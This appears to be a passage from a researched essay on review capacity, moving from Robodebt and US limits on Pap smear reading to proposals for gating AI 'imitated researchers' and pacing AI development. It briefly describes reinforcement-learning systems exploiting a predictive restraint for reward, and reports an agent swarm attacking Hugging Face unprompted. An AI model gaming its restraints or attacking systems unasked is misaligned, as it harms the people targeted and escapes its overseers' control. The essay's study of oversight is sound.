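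HR Career's *Unlawful debts date back* reports that Christian Porter, then Attorney-General, drew the same distinction in 2020. He said the debts were legally insufficient because of "the fact of the averaging of the data", not because people had been removed from the process. He accepted that the practice before 2015 had not been a sufficient basis for debts either. The Guardian reported confidential advice to ministers that the fault applied to all versions of the practice. It also reported that the government had no plans to repay the earlier debts because it thought the people affected would be too hard to identify.

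The scheme therefore spread an existing fault to many more cases and removed the inquiries that had kept it rare. The table separates these two effects. The 76% is the share of cases that ended in averaged debts by January 2017, and the 783,000 is the department's planned total for the year. The 5% is only an assumption about how often officers had resorted to averaging.

| Cases a year | Averaged debts if 5% of cases end in one | Averaged debts if 76% do |
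|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 15,200 |
| 783,000 | 39,150 | 595,080 |

The higher volume alone multiplies the number of averaged debts by 39, dropping the officers' inquiries multiplies it by 15, and together they multiply it by 595. If officers had averaged in more than 5% of cases, dropping their inquiries would have mattered less. But even if they had averaged in every case, officers could have reached only about a fifth as many people in a year as the 99,404 who had averaged debts by late January 2017.

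### Five years from the first warning to the end

The first warning came in late 2014, before the scheme began, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 Human Services told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By March the proposal for Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services staff while the proposal was being prepared.

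The scheme's effects became obvious within months of its full launch in September 2016. By December the press had published many accounts of people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom first heard about the debts from debt collectors. One report concerned a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister that month to explain why averaging gave wrong answers.

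The department paused the scheme in January 2017, and Glenn's investigation could have ended it. He criticised the letters, the website and the planning, and recommended testing a large sample of the debts. But he was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information available to the department, and ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. He had seen the 2014 legal advice, along with an explanation that the department had since changed its plan so that recipients could correct the data, but the plan had included that opportunity from the start. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it.

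Appeals did not stop the scheme either. Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, cancelled debts because an average could not prove them. The department recalculated those debts as directed but continued to average everyone else's income. It did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish its decisions at that level, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the opinion completed or acted on it.

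Two Federal Court cases forced a decision in 2019. In the first, *Masterton*, the department reduced the debt to nil, hoping to end the case without a ruling, but it also sought the Solicitor-General's advice, which he gave in September. In November the government settled the second case, *Amato*, and accepted a court declaration that averaged income could not establish a debt. That month it announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone, about five years after its own lawyers' first warning.

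Repayment took even longer. In May 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel another A$1.751 billion in debts. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* recounts that in June 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement of a further A$112 million, including legal costs. The Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence about what officials had known. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the class action's lawyers appealed in September 2024 and that the court approved another A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, nearly eleven years after officers stopped writing to employers.

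Each successful appeal corrected one debt, but the software kept producing others in the same way. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that officials identify tribunal decisions with wider legal importance and bring them to senior staff, and that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions. It also recommended making the rules behind automated decisions available to independent experts.

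### What the slower practice caught

Officers' inquiries caught innocent mismatches. Glenn reports that the share of investigations that went no further after the department contacted the recipient rose from 17% in 2007–08 to 25.5% in 2009–10. At 20,000 cases a year, that is about 4,000 people a year whose records looked wrong but who faced no debt.

Glenn was reassured to find that the share was also about 20% under the automated scheme. It should have been higher, because officers had been investigating the riskiest mismatches, while the software was working through all of them, and less risky mismatches are more likely to have innocent explanations. In the 2015 pilot, 76.8% of cases in targeted risk categories ended in a debt, compared with 69.6% overall. The steady share therefore suggests that the software was turning some innocent mismatches into debts.

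In six of the complaints that Glenn describes, reassessment reduced the debts from a total of A$20,597 to A$1,717, usually using payslips or other details of earnings. These people had complained, so their debts were probably less accurate than most. One of them, whom Glenn calls Ms H, had left her job in November 2010 and said so when she claimed benefits, but her employer reported that she had worked the whole year. The software calculated a debt of A$5,874.53. An officer who reassessed the debt made the same mistake at first, and it was reduced to zero only later.

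Officers could be wrong about the law as well. They had averaged as a last resort for many years, and no one stopped them. When payslips did not show how much a person had earned each day, they also used income apportionment, which could assign real earnings to the wrong fortnight. *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025), a government paper, traces the method to at least the early 1990s and attributes it to a genuine misunderstanding of the law. *Lessons in lawfulness* (Anderson, 2023) reports that the Ombudsman learned of the problem only in February 2023.

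Neither fault came to light while volume was low. The low volume may have helped to hide them, because a few people with doubtful debts scattered over many years are unlikely to attract journalists or lawyers. Under Robodebt, the problem with averaging became public in about four months, but the people who received the letters suffered greatly.

Low volume made errors rarer, but it also gave officers time to look for payslips and made the department choose cases where a debt was likely. Most of this protection came from the work on each case, which is why the 100,000 reviews of 2015–16 were already defective even though officers were still in charge. If the department had sent only 20,000 letters a year under the new rules, it would have harmed far fewer people but treated each of them just as badly.

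### What a faithful copy of an officer would have done

Robodebt's software copied a rule that officers sometimes used, but not their judgement about when to use it. A faithful imitator of a careful officer would have read Ms H's file and written to her employer before calculating anything. The scheme is therefore poor evidence against the argument that equal outputs deserve equal trust.

At 783,000 cases a year, though, the imitator would have written to employers far more often than officers ever did, and employers would have had no more payroll staff to reply. If each case needed one request and employers could answer 200,000 a year, ten times the old number of cases, about three-quarters of the requests would have gone unanswered. In those cases, the imitator would have tried every possible means of finding the actual income and then averaged income, as the officer it copied would have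 done.

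## The legal limit on cervical smears read per day

American law limits how many cervical smear slides one person may read in a day. A laboratory that receives more slides than its staff are allowed to read must find more readers or let the slides wait. By contrast, each doctor at Cigna signed as many denials as the queue contained.

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells from the cervix on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, a specialist in recognising abnormal cells, searches the slide for signs of cancer or of changes that may lead to it. A pathologist looks at every slide the cytotechnologist finds suspicious, but usually nobody rechecks the negative ones. If the cytotechnologist misses an abnormality, the woman may not learn of it until her next test or until she has symptoms.

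### Pap mills

In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported on "Pap mills", cheap laboratories that gave the people reading smears an incentive to rush. According to a summary by IRE, an association of investigative journalists, the article estimated that about one in four cases of cancer went undetected. Walt Bogdanich won a 1988 Pulitzer Prize for the series.

The Los Angeles Times' *Tarzana Lab to Lose Medi-Cal, Medicare for Cancer Tests* reports that some laboratories paid readers for each specimen, and that some readers got through four times as many as experts recommended. Laboratories also sold the test at a loss to attract other business from doctors. Some charged as little as $1, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests*, and a laboratory can't pay anyone to examine a specimen for long at that price.

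Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). The limit on slides became a central part of the new system, as Paxton (2010) recounts in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*.

### What the law requires

The detailed rule is section 493.1274 of title 42 in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. It has five main parts.

- Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, counting their work at every laboratory.
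- Reading 100 slides must take at least an eight-hour workday. Someone who reads for four hours may examine only 50.
- A supervisor sets a personal limit for each reader, based on the reader's accuracy, and reassesses it at least every six months.
- A second qualified person rechecks at least 10% of the smears that readers judged negative. The sample includes random cases and patients at higher risk, and the laboratory must finish these rechecks before it reports the results.
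- When a patient turns out to have a high-grade abnormality or cancer, the laboratory looks again at any of her negative slides from the previous five years that it still has.

At the maximum pace, each slide gets 4.8 minutes, 20 times as long as each proposal got when the reviewers in the earlier example divided their time equally.

Ann Moriarty, who chaired the College of American Pathologists' cytopathology committee, told Paxton that regulators had chosen the original numbers "without any scientific backing". Other countries chose very different daily limits, which PathologyOutlines lists as 80 slides in Canada, 70 in Australia, 25 to 50 in Italy and 32 in the United Kingdom. New York State allows 80 smears a day, or up to 96 for an especially accurate reader. In August 2026, the state's Department of Health used its *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) to propose raising the limit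 to 100 for everyone.

Moriarty credits the workload limits with much of the improvement in smear reading since 1988. That is an informed opinion, but laboratories also changed how they prepare slides and began testing for the virus that causes most cervical cancers, so it is hard to say how much the limits contributed.

### Machines that choose where to look

In 2003 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans a slide and directs the reader to 22 small areas. If all 22 look normal, the reader may call the slide negative without examining the rest. If anything looks abnormal, the reader must examine the whole slide by hand. The FDA limited readers using the system to 200 slides a day, twice the limit for manual reading.

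The evidence for such a high limit was thin. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) point out in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* that the trial behind the approval involved eight readers. The fastest was credited with an average of 230 slides a day, but that person had read for an average of 4.5 hours a day, and the figure assumed the same pace for eight hours.

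Laboratories and inspectors also disagreed about how to count a slide that a reader examined both ways, until the FDA settled the matter in July 2010. A slide counts as half if the reader looks only at the fields of view, as one if the reader examines the whole slide by hand, and as one and a half if the reader does both. The total may not exceed 100 a day.

If a reader examines a share *f* of the slides both ways, the daily maximum is 100/(0.5 + *f*) slides. A reader who fully examines 20% of slides may read 143 a day, and one who fully examines only 3% may read 189. The count fairly reflects the work involved, but it gives a reader close to the limit an incentive to dismiss slight doubts, because calling a slide negative uses half a slide of the allowance and examining it fully uses one and a half.

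### Whether faster readers miss more

Elsheikh and colleagues tested how speed affected three cytotechnologists at a laboratory in Indianapolis. Over eight weeks, the three read 9,667 slides with the imaging system. They worked at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for another three. For the last two weeks, the researchers asked them to aim for a pace about 15% faster still. Colleagues reread every slide.

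| | Usual pace | Fastest pace |
|---|---|---|
| Slides a day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides examined in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides called abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Missed cases as a share of abnormal findings | 3.8% | 7.0% |

For the fastest pace, the paper reports that 8.3% of slides were called abnormal, but the three readers' individual counts give 8.6%. Either figure is a clear drop from 10.4%. The rise in missed cases is less certain because the counts are small, going from 11 to 21. If speed made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. Elsheikh and colleagues got a more convincing result by tripling the number of missed cases, since earlier research suggested that rereading catches only about 30% of them, but tripling the counts doesn't add any evidence.

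Under the 2010 counting rule, 118.5 slides, a fifth of them examined in full, count as about 83. The legal maximum for the 6.7 hours a day that the readers spent on slides is 84. Their accuracy therefore seems to have fallen while they were working within the legal limit.

This was a small study, and the readers knew that colleagues would check everything, which may have made them less careful. But other research supports its finding. Elsheikh (2015) describes a similar experiment with a different imaging system, in which three readers also missed more as they sped up. He also summarises a review of earlier studies, this time counting every slide as one. Below 60 slides a day, workload did not affect accuracy. Between 60 and 103, the imaging system consistently helped readers find more high-grade abnormalities, and above 103 it no longer did.

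The machines' advantage may also depend on how rushed the manual readers were. *Assessment of manual workload limits in gynecologic cytology* compares three large trials. When manual readers examined no more than 50 slides a day and spent at least six minutes on each, automated reading was significantly less sensitive than manual reading to some kinds of abnormal cell.

In September 2011 the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that a laboratory's readers using imaging systems average no more than 70 slides a day, as the FDA counts them. It also recommended that they read for at most seven hours a day and fully examine at least 15% of slides, which limits the temptation to skip the second look. The society presented this advice to a federal advisory committee (American Society of Cytopathology, 2012). The ASCT, a society of cytotechnologists, agreed in *Workload Recommendation On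 Automated Pap Test Screening* (2012) that the federal limit of 100, which still applies, was too high. Gill (2012), a consultant, told the committee in *Automated Cytology Workload* that almost any lower limit would be an improvement but that changing the number would not be enough.

### Reading with AI

In January 2024, the FDA authorised Hologic's Genius, an AI-assisted system that photographs the whole slide and uses an algorithm to select a gallery of cells for the reader to examine on a screen. According to the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, each case counts as half a slide, so a reader may review 200 cases a day, at an average of 2.4 minutes each.

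Hologic compared Genius with manual reading on 1,994 slides at four laboratories. Readers and pathologists called 8.3% of abnormal slides negative with Genius and 9.9% with manual reading, a difference that could be due to chance. With Genius, they did clearly better at identifying high-grade abnormalities and cancers, correctly placing 81.5% in that group instead of 74.0%. But they also wrongly placed 5.2% of the other slides in that group, compared with 2.8% with manual reading.

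The case for doubling the workload rests on comparing the 12 cytotechnologists in the study with one another, which does not show that a given reader can speed up safely. Their median time per case ranged from 46 to 148 seconds, and the faster ones were about as good at finding abnormalities as the slower ones, but some people may be fast because they are skilled. Accuracy fell in the Indianapolis study, which compared the same people at different speeds. The readers also fitted the work around other duties, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well they would do in the last hour of a day with 200 cases. More than 30% of the slides at each laboratory were abnormal, compared with about 10% in Indianapolis, and the experiment with cluttered pictures of tools showed that people search less well when there is seldom anything to find.

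Regulators have since paid more attention to where people read slides than to how many they read. In September 2025 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which enforces CLIA, withdrew permission to review digital images of these slides away from the laboratory. ASCP (2026), a pathologists' society, disputes the agency's reading of the law. In July 2026 CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for information about AI in laboratory testing but did not propose a rule, according to Innolitics' *CMS Is Reopening the Boundary Between AI Medical-Device Software and Clinical Laboratories* (2026).

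### What rechecking one slide in ten can find

The 10% recheck works partly as a sampled audit. Suppose a laboratory judges 2,000 smears negative and each judgment has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, so that ten are wrong on average. The laboratory rechecks 200 at random, and the rechecker makes no mistakes. The chance that all 200 were judged correctly is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so the laboratory finds at least one error about 63% of the time. On average it corrects one of the ten wrong results and sends out the other nine.

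Finding no errors is only mildly reassuring. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random items is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after a clean check of 200 slides, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1.5%, which would allow for about 30 wrong results among the 2,000.

Real rechecks also miss many errors. If they catch 30% of them, the estimate that Elsheikh and colleagues cite, the laboratory finds at least one error only 26% of the time, and a recheck that finds no errors rules out only error rates above 5%.

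| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks needed if rechecking is perfect | If it catches 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1,000,000 |

Someone who passes 100 slides a day as negative would have about 2,500 of them rechecked in a year. Even with perfect rechecking, it would take 120 years to show that this person makes a particular mistake less than once in 100,000 slides. If the mistake is severe enough to matter at that rate, rechecking a sample is not enough, and the laboratory would have to check every slide for it or prevent it some other way.

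The audit is not much better at telling ordinary readers apart. In six months of the same person's work, a recheck that catches 30% of errors would find about two mistakes if the reader's error rate were 0.5% and about four if it were 1%. But about one time in eight, the recheck would find four or more mistakes by a reader with the lower rate. CAP Today's *Imaging systems, workload limits, and screening accuracy* describes a review that also concluded that the federal checks are not enough to judge how well people read smears in practice.

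Sampling is more useful when one cause produces many errors. Suppose a reader regularly mistakes a certain kind of abnormal cell for a harmless one, and this causes all ten wrong results in every batch of 2,000 slides. A perfect recheck of 10% of the slides would miss all of these errors in four successive batches only about 2% of the time. Once the laboratory notices the pattern, it can retrain the reader and look for the same cells on earlier slides. If the ten errors were unrelated, finding one would not help the other nine patients.

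### The costs of a ceiling

Elsheikh (2015) puts the number of Pap tests in the United States at 65 million a year. If people read all of them by hand and worked 230 days a year, the country would need at least 2,800 full-time readers at 100 slides a day, 4,000 at 70 and nearly 9,000 at Britain's 32. Cytotechnologists were already in short supply in 2010, which was one reason laboratories wanted the imaging systems.

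A laboratory without enough readers accumulates a backlog. If ten people work at the limit and 1,100 slides arrive each day, 2,000 slides are waiting after 20 working days. Delay can harm a patient who needs treatment, but doctors and patients notice late results and complain, whereas a missed abnormality can stay hidden for years. Restrictions on where people may read slides make shortages harder to manage, and pathology directors quoted in CAP Today's *In support of remote cytology workflows* (2026) warn that the new restriction could reduce access to care.

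The limit also depends on laboratories keeping good records. Robert Bredt, who inspected laboratories for the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that he had never seen one catch one of its own readers going over the limit. The laboratories checked that nobody had exceeded 100 slides but often failed to adjust that number for the hours worked. When inspectors find a breach, the laboratory has to reread all the slides that the reader examined that day.

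Under the regulation, the maximum "must not be employed as an individual's performance target". Yet Bredt estimated that laboratories set the personal limit at the maximum for 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists, which suggests that few supervisors adjusted the limit to the individual. Hologic advertises the half-slide count as a way to increase "workload potential".

People can turn a number into a target even when nobody tells them to. The researchers in Indianapolis told their three readers that they had no quota, but the readers set one for themselves, and two used a timer to keep pace. They stopped asking colleagues about difficult slides because it took too long. Sometimes they could not tell whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier.

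## Proposals to slow or gate an imitated researcher

The American limit on smears caps how much work one checker may take on. Most proposals for imitated researchers, and for automated AI research in general, instead restrict the work itself. They differ in what they hold back and who decides.

| Proposal | What it holds back | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Asking when unsure | Actions on which plausible models of the researcher disagree | The researcher |
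| Bounded emulation | Abilities beyond the human range | The developer and the user |
| Matching output to review | Work beyond what reviewers can check | The institution, or a regulator |
| Copying the reviewers | Proposals that the copied reviewers reject | The copies |
| Pacing the whole field | The use of new AI models to build their successors | Companies, and governments if they legislate |

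### Asking the researcher when unsure

In their 2022 paper, Cohen and colleagues describe an imitator that hands some decisions back to its demonstrator.

1. The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator, each a complete rule for how that person might act, and gives each model a weight.
2. When the demonstrator chooses an action, the imitator raises the weight of models that gave the action a high probability and lowers the weight of the others.
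3. Before each new action, the imitator ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
4. It gives each possible action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it.
5. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, the demonstrator chooses the action.

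Suppose an imitator has to choose between submitting a paper and running another test, and three models of the researcher are still plausible.

| | Submit the paper | Run another test | Ask the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 40% | |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | |
| Model C | 70% | 30% | |
| Imitator | 50% | 30% | 20% |

In the paper's toy example, the demonstrator works for a travel agency and chooses the features of restaurants for three fussy clients, who leave if the choices stop suiting them. The imitator begins with about half a million models and is very cautious. At step 1,000 of one run, the leading model gave one choice a probability of 22%, but the imitator used 11% because a model with about four million times less weight still counted as plausible. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the demonstrator an average of 487 times per run, and no client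 left. That is 1.5% of all steps, but about 4% of the steps that needed a decision, since in most steps no client needed a restaurant.

The main theorem compares two runs of *t* steps in the same environment. The demonstrator chooses every action in one, and the imitator acts in the other, asking when unsure. Let *p* be the probability of some bad event in the demonstrator's run, *w* the starting weight of the true model and |A| the number of possible actions, and let *s* = |A|(24/*w* + 12)/α³. The probability that the bad event happens in the imitator's run, while the true model stays among the plausible ones, is at most

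*t*²*s* / [log(*t*²*s*/27*p*) − 3 log log(1 + *t*^(2/3) *s*^(1/3) / 3*p*^(1/3))]³

The true model stays plausible throughout with a probability of at least 1 − α/*w*. For a fixed number of steps, the limit shrinks towards zero as *p* does, so an event that the demonstrator would almost never cause is also unlikely with the imitator. Another theorem shows that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, taken over all future steps, has an expected value of at most *s*, so the imitator must ask less and less often.

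The limit is far too loose to give a useful number. In the restaurant example, if all the models start with equal weight, the limit exceeds 100% unless *p* is smaller than one divided by a number with more than 20 billion billion digits. The imitator did much better in practice, so the theorem mainly shows that the approach can work in principle. Cohen and colleagues also note that the list must include a model that matches the demonstrator exactly, which is often unrealistic, and that they have no general method for choosing α.

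Even a tight limit would not restrict volume, because both runs have the same number of steps. A researcher who could write 10,000 proposals would also make about 200 bad ones, so the theorem does not rule out 200 bad proposals from the imitation.

Having to ask the researcher questions slows the imitator at first. If the researcher can answer ten questions a week and the imitator asks about 4% of its proposals, it can make only 250 proposals a week before it has to wait. Once that share falls to 0.1%, it can make 10,000. The restriction loosens as the copy improves, which makes sense as a guard against poor copying but leaves the institution least protected when output is highest. The researcher's answers are also a poor substitute for review, because the imitator asks what the researcher would do and will pick up any blind spots the researcher has.

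Cohen and colleagues apply the same idea to language models in their 2025 paper. The predictive model that developers use to restrain reinforcement learning assigns a little probability to strange actions in unfamiliar situations, because it can't rule out that a person would take them. A system can exploit this if those actions earn it more reward. They fine-tuned a language model and found some evidence that the problem could matter in practice. They propose changing the rule from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do" by replacing the predictive model with the cautious imitator.

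Cohen and colleagues accept that the cautious imitator may need people to keep answering its questions, which could be a significant drawback. According to a forum summary of the work by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, nobody can yet compute the method without approximations. One reader there objected that people may want an AI to reach ordinary goals by unusual means. A cure for malaria would be welcome even if no researcher would have taken the steps that led to it.

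### Keeping copies within the human range

The AI company Conjecture proposed limiting what a copy can do. Its "cognitive emulation" would reproduce human reasoning in parts that developers can understand, without simulating a brain. Developers could then predict the system's abilities and keep them close to a person's. Conjecture argues that laws and institutions rely on an unstated assumption that nobody is vastly more capable than a human, and that people understand the failures of human thinking far better than those of other kinds of thinking. It admits that this would be a slower way to build general AI, and it shared few technical details to avoid helping competitors.

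Under Conjecture's test, replacing the people in any safety scheme with emulations should not drastically change how the scheme behaves. Speed makes this test hard to pass. An emulation might reason like a person but write in seconds what takes a person hours, and answer every message at once. Many expectations about society depend on people needing time to coordinate. For example, protests against an authoritarian government usually start small, and the police can break them up before many others join. A group that could agree on a plan in seconds might behave very differently, even if its members were as clever and decent as ordinary people.

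Taken literally, the test rules out an emulation that produces more than people can review. If a journal replaced one of its authors with an emulation that submitted 10,000 papers a week, the journal would certainly behave differently. Staying within the human range would therefore require limits on speed and the number of copies, as well as on ability. Conjecture does not set such limits, and they would remove most of the extra labour that makes copies attractive.

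### Releasing no more than people can check

A limit on output directly reduces the volume to be reviewed. Naito (2026) states in *Flow-by-Flow* that proper review is possible only if the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs does not exceed the reviewers' available time. In the earlier example, reviewing the copies' proposals would take a thousand times the hours available.

Naito wants institutions to control the flow of submissions without judging their quality, because people who judge quality use up the review time they are trying to save, and AI judges make mistakes too. The institution would instead score each submission on features a computer can count, such as pages, claims and references, and admit submissions until their total score reached the limit of the reviewers' time. One way to admit more is to make submitters wait, with the wait tied to their identity. For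 this to work with an imitated researcher, all the copies would have to share one identity, as they would under a journal's submission fee.

Some institutions already face this pressure. Naito reports that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Earlier research found that patent examiners who had less time per application searched less and granted more patents, and that the patents they granted were weaker. In 2026 the main preprint site for physics and computer science limited each submitter to two papers a month.

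If output keeps growing by a constant percentage, hiring reviewers only delays the overload. At 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones it by 2.6 years. If research agents multiply as fast as Lermen projected, doubling every seven months, the delay is seven months. A cap stops the number of items from growing, although each item may still take longer to check.

Naito does not present the cap as a permanent solution. In a simulation, the cap kept the work within reviewers' capacity for a median of three years longer than extra reviewing alone, but most simulated cases lost this advantage if the cap's effect faded within about six years. The simulation's inputs were assumed rather than measured. The proposal mainly concerns institutions that anyone can submit to, such as journals and agencies. Unlike a laboratory that runs its own copies, these institutions cannot limit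 the work they receive by running fewer copies.

A cap on all proposals makes reviewers spend time on ones that could do little harm. An institution could instead let the copies run computer simulations freely and require full review only of actions that are expensive or hard to undo, such as starting a clinical trial or releasing an AI model. If reviewers can check ten proposals a week and a share *q* of proposals needs checking, the copies can produce up to 10/*q* proposals a week without creating a queue.

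| Share of proposals that need full review | Most the copies can produce in a week |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 |
| 10% | 100 |
| 1% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 |

Reviewing only the proposals that are hard to undo is the most promising way to keep much of the speed, but it depends on sorting the proposals correctly. If 9,900 proposals a week go through as harmless and 1% of those are hard to undo, 99 risky proposals take effect unreviewed, and about two of them are bad. The institution would do better to sort proposals by type of action, such as spending money or changing shared data, than to ask the copies how risky each one is. Software can recognise the type, much as a broker's software can check the size of an order. Knight Capital's many small orders added up to a disastrous loss, so the institution would also need to limit the total that goes through unreviewed.

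Whether a review is worth the delay also depends on the harm at stake. If 2% of proposals are bad and reviewers catch 80% of those, checking 100 proposals stops 1.6 bad ones on average and delays 98 good ones. Leaving aside the reviewers' pay, the review is worthwhile if a bad proposal does more than about 61 times as much harm as delaying a good one. A bad proposal for a simulation that anyone can rerun would rarely do that much harm, but one for a clinical trial easily could.

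Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those used in hiring and lending, but does not limit how much work the overseers receive. Overseers must be able to monitor a system and to detect and deal with anything abnormal. They should also be aware that they may come to trust it too much. Naito objects that these requirements assume reviewers still have time to examine what they approve.

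The EU AI Act's duties for most high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, which took effect six days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, the new date is 2 August 2028. Even then, Article 14 would not cover many imitated researchers, because the Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research.

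### Copying the reviewers too

If developers can copy a researcher, they can presumably copy the researcher's reviewers, since the distributional-equivalence argument applies to them too. Copies of a reviewer who catches 80% of bad proposals would also catch about 80%, and with enough copies every proposal could get the equivalent of a four-hour review. About 40 bad proposals a week would still get through, as they would with a thousand human reviewers. The case for these copies is stronger than for the AI referees that journals have tried, because the institution would know roughly how good the copies were from the reviewers they imitate.

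But the copies bring less independent judgement than the same number of people. Suppose one misconception lies behind all 200 bad proposals in a week, and any given reviewer has a 20% chance of sharing it. If many different people review the proposals, they catch about 160. If copies of one person review them all, there is an 80% chance that they catch all 200 and a 20% chance that they catch none. An average of 40 bad proposals escape in both cases, but only the copies are likely to miss all 200 in the same week. Having copies of three different people read every proposal would cut that risk to 0.8% if the three had unrelated blind spots, though people who trained in the same field often share them.

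Copied reviewers also can't speed up the physical world. If they run 100 times faster than people, a six-month drug trial takes 50 years of their working time. A faithful copy of a careful reviewer would still wait for the trial to finish before approving the drug. Speed is more worrying in research where the original reviewers never had to insist on waiting, because new evidence kept arriving anyway. Over a year, a human reviewer hears about failed replications and surprising results from other laboratories, but copies that get through a year's reviewing in under four days would hear about almost none.

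Many mistakes also surface only after reviewers have approved them. Naito gives the example of a 2020 paper on the drug hydroxychloroquine that passed peer review but relied on data nobody could verify. Before it was retracted, it led the World Health Organization to pause part of a major trial. Outside readers could question the paper while few other studies depended on it. By then, fast copies of researchers might have written hundreds of papers that relied on it, each approved by copied reviewers who trusted the first paper, as their originals would have.

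Someone also has to be accountable for the decisions. A regulator can question a reviewer, take away a licence or impose a fine, but these measures have little effect on a copy that an operator can delete and restart. If the original reviewer is accountable, that person is responsible for thousands of decisions they have never seen. Naito cites Madeleine Elish's term for someone in this position, a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. A company could accept legal responsibility for the copies, which would at least give it a reason to limit how many it ran.

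Naito also rejects the general claim that AI can check AI, because somebody then has to check the checker. This is less of a problem for copied reviewers, because their originals could review a random sample of the same proposals and compare verdicts. They would soon notice a bad copy. But as with rechecked smears, a modest sample could not rule out rare mistakes, and the comparison would miss any mistake that the original and the copy both make.

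### Slowing the whole field

An institution that limits its own copies may fall behind one that doesn't. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a joint letter about this problem, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that automated AI research could move faster than people can understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing such research. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the first day's count of signatures, which later rose to 1,171.

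The letter does not call for a slowdown yet or specify what should trigger one. This probably made it easier for people with different views to sign, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, but it leaves open who would decide and what they would measure. John Schulman, another signatory, wanted companies to start designing mechanisms for slowing down before the government became involved.

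Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now, he argued, even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, having companies and democratic governments agree on limits, and seeking cooperation with authoritarian states.

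In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. Amodei considers stopping neither possible nor desirable. His case depends on good practice and a moderate delay being enough to make AI safe. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

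Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law. Its most specific measure is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

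Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Häggström reaches a similar view with simpler arithmetic. If six more generations of Claude follow once AI can build its own successors, six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

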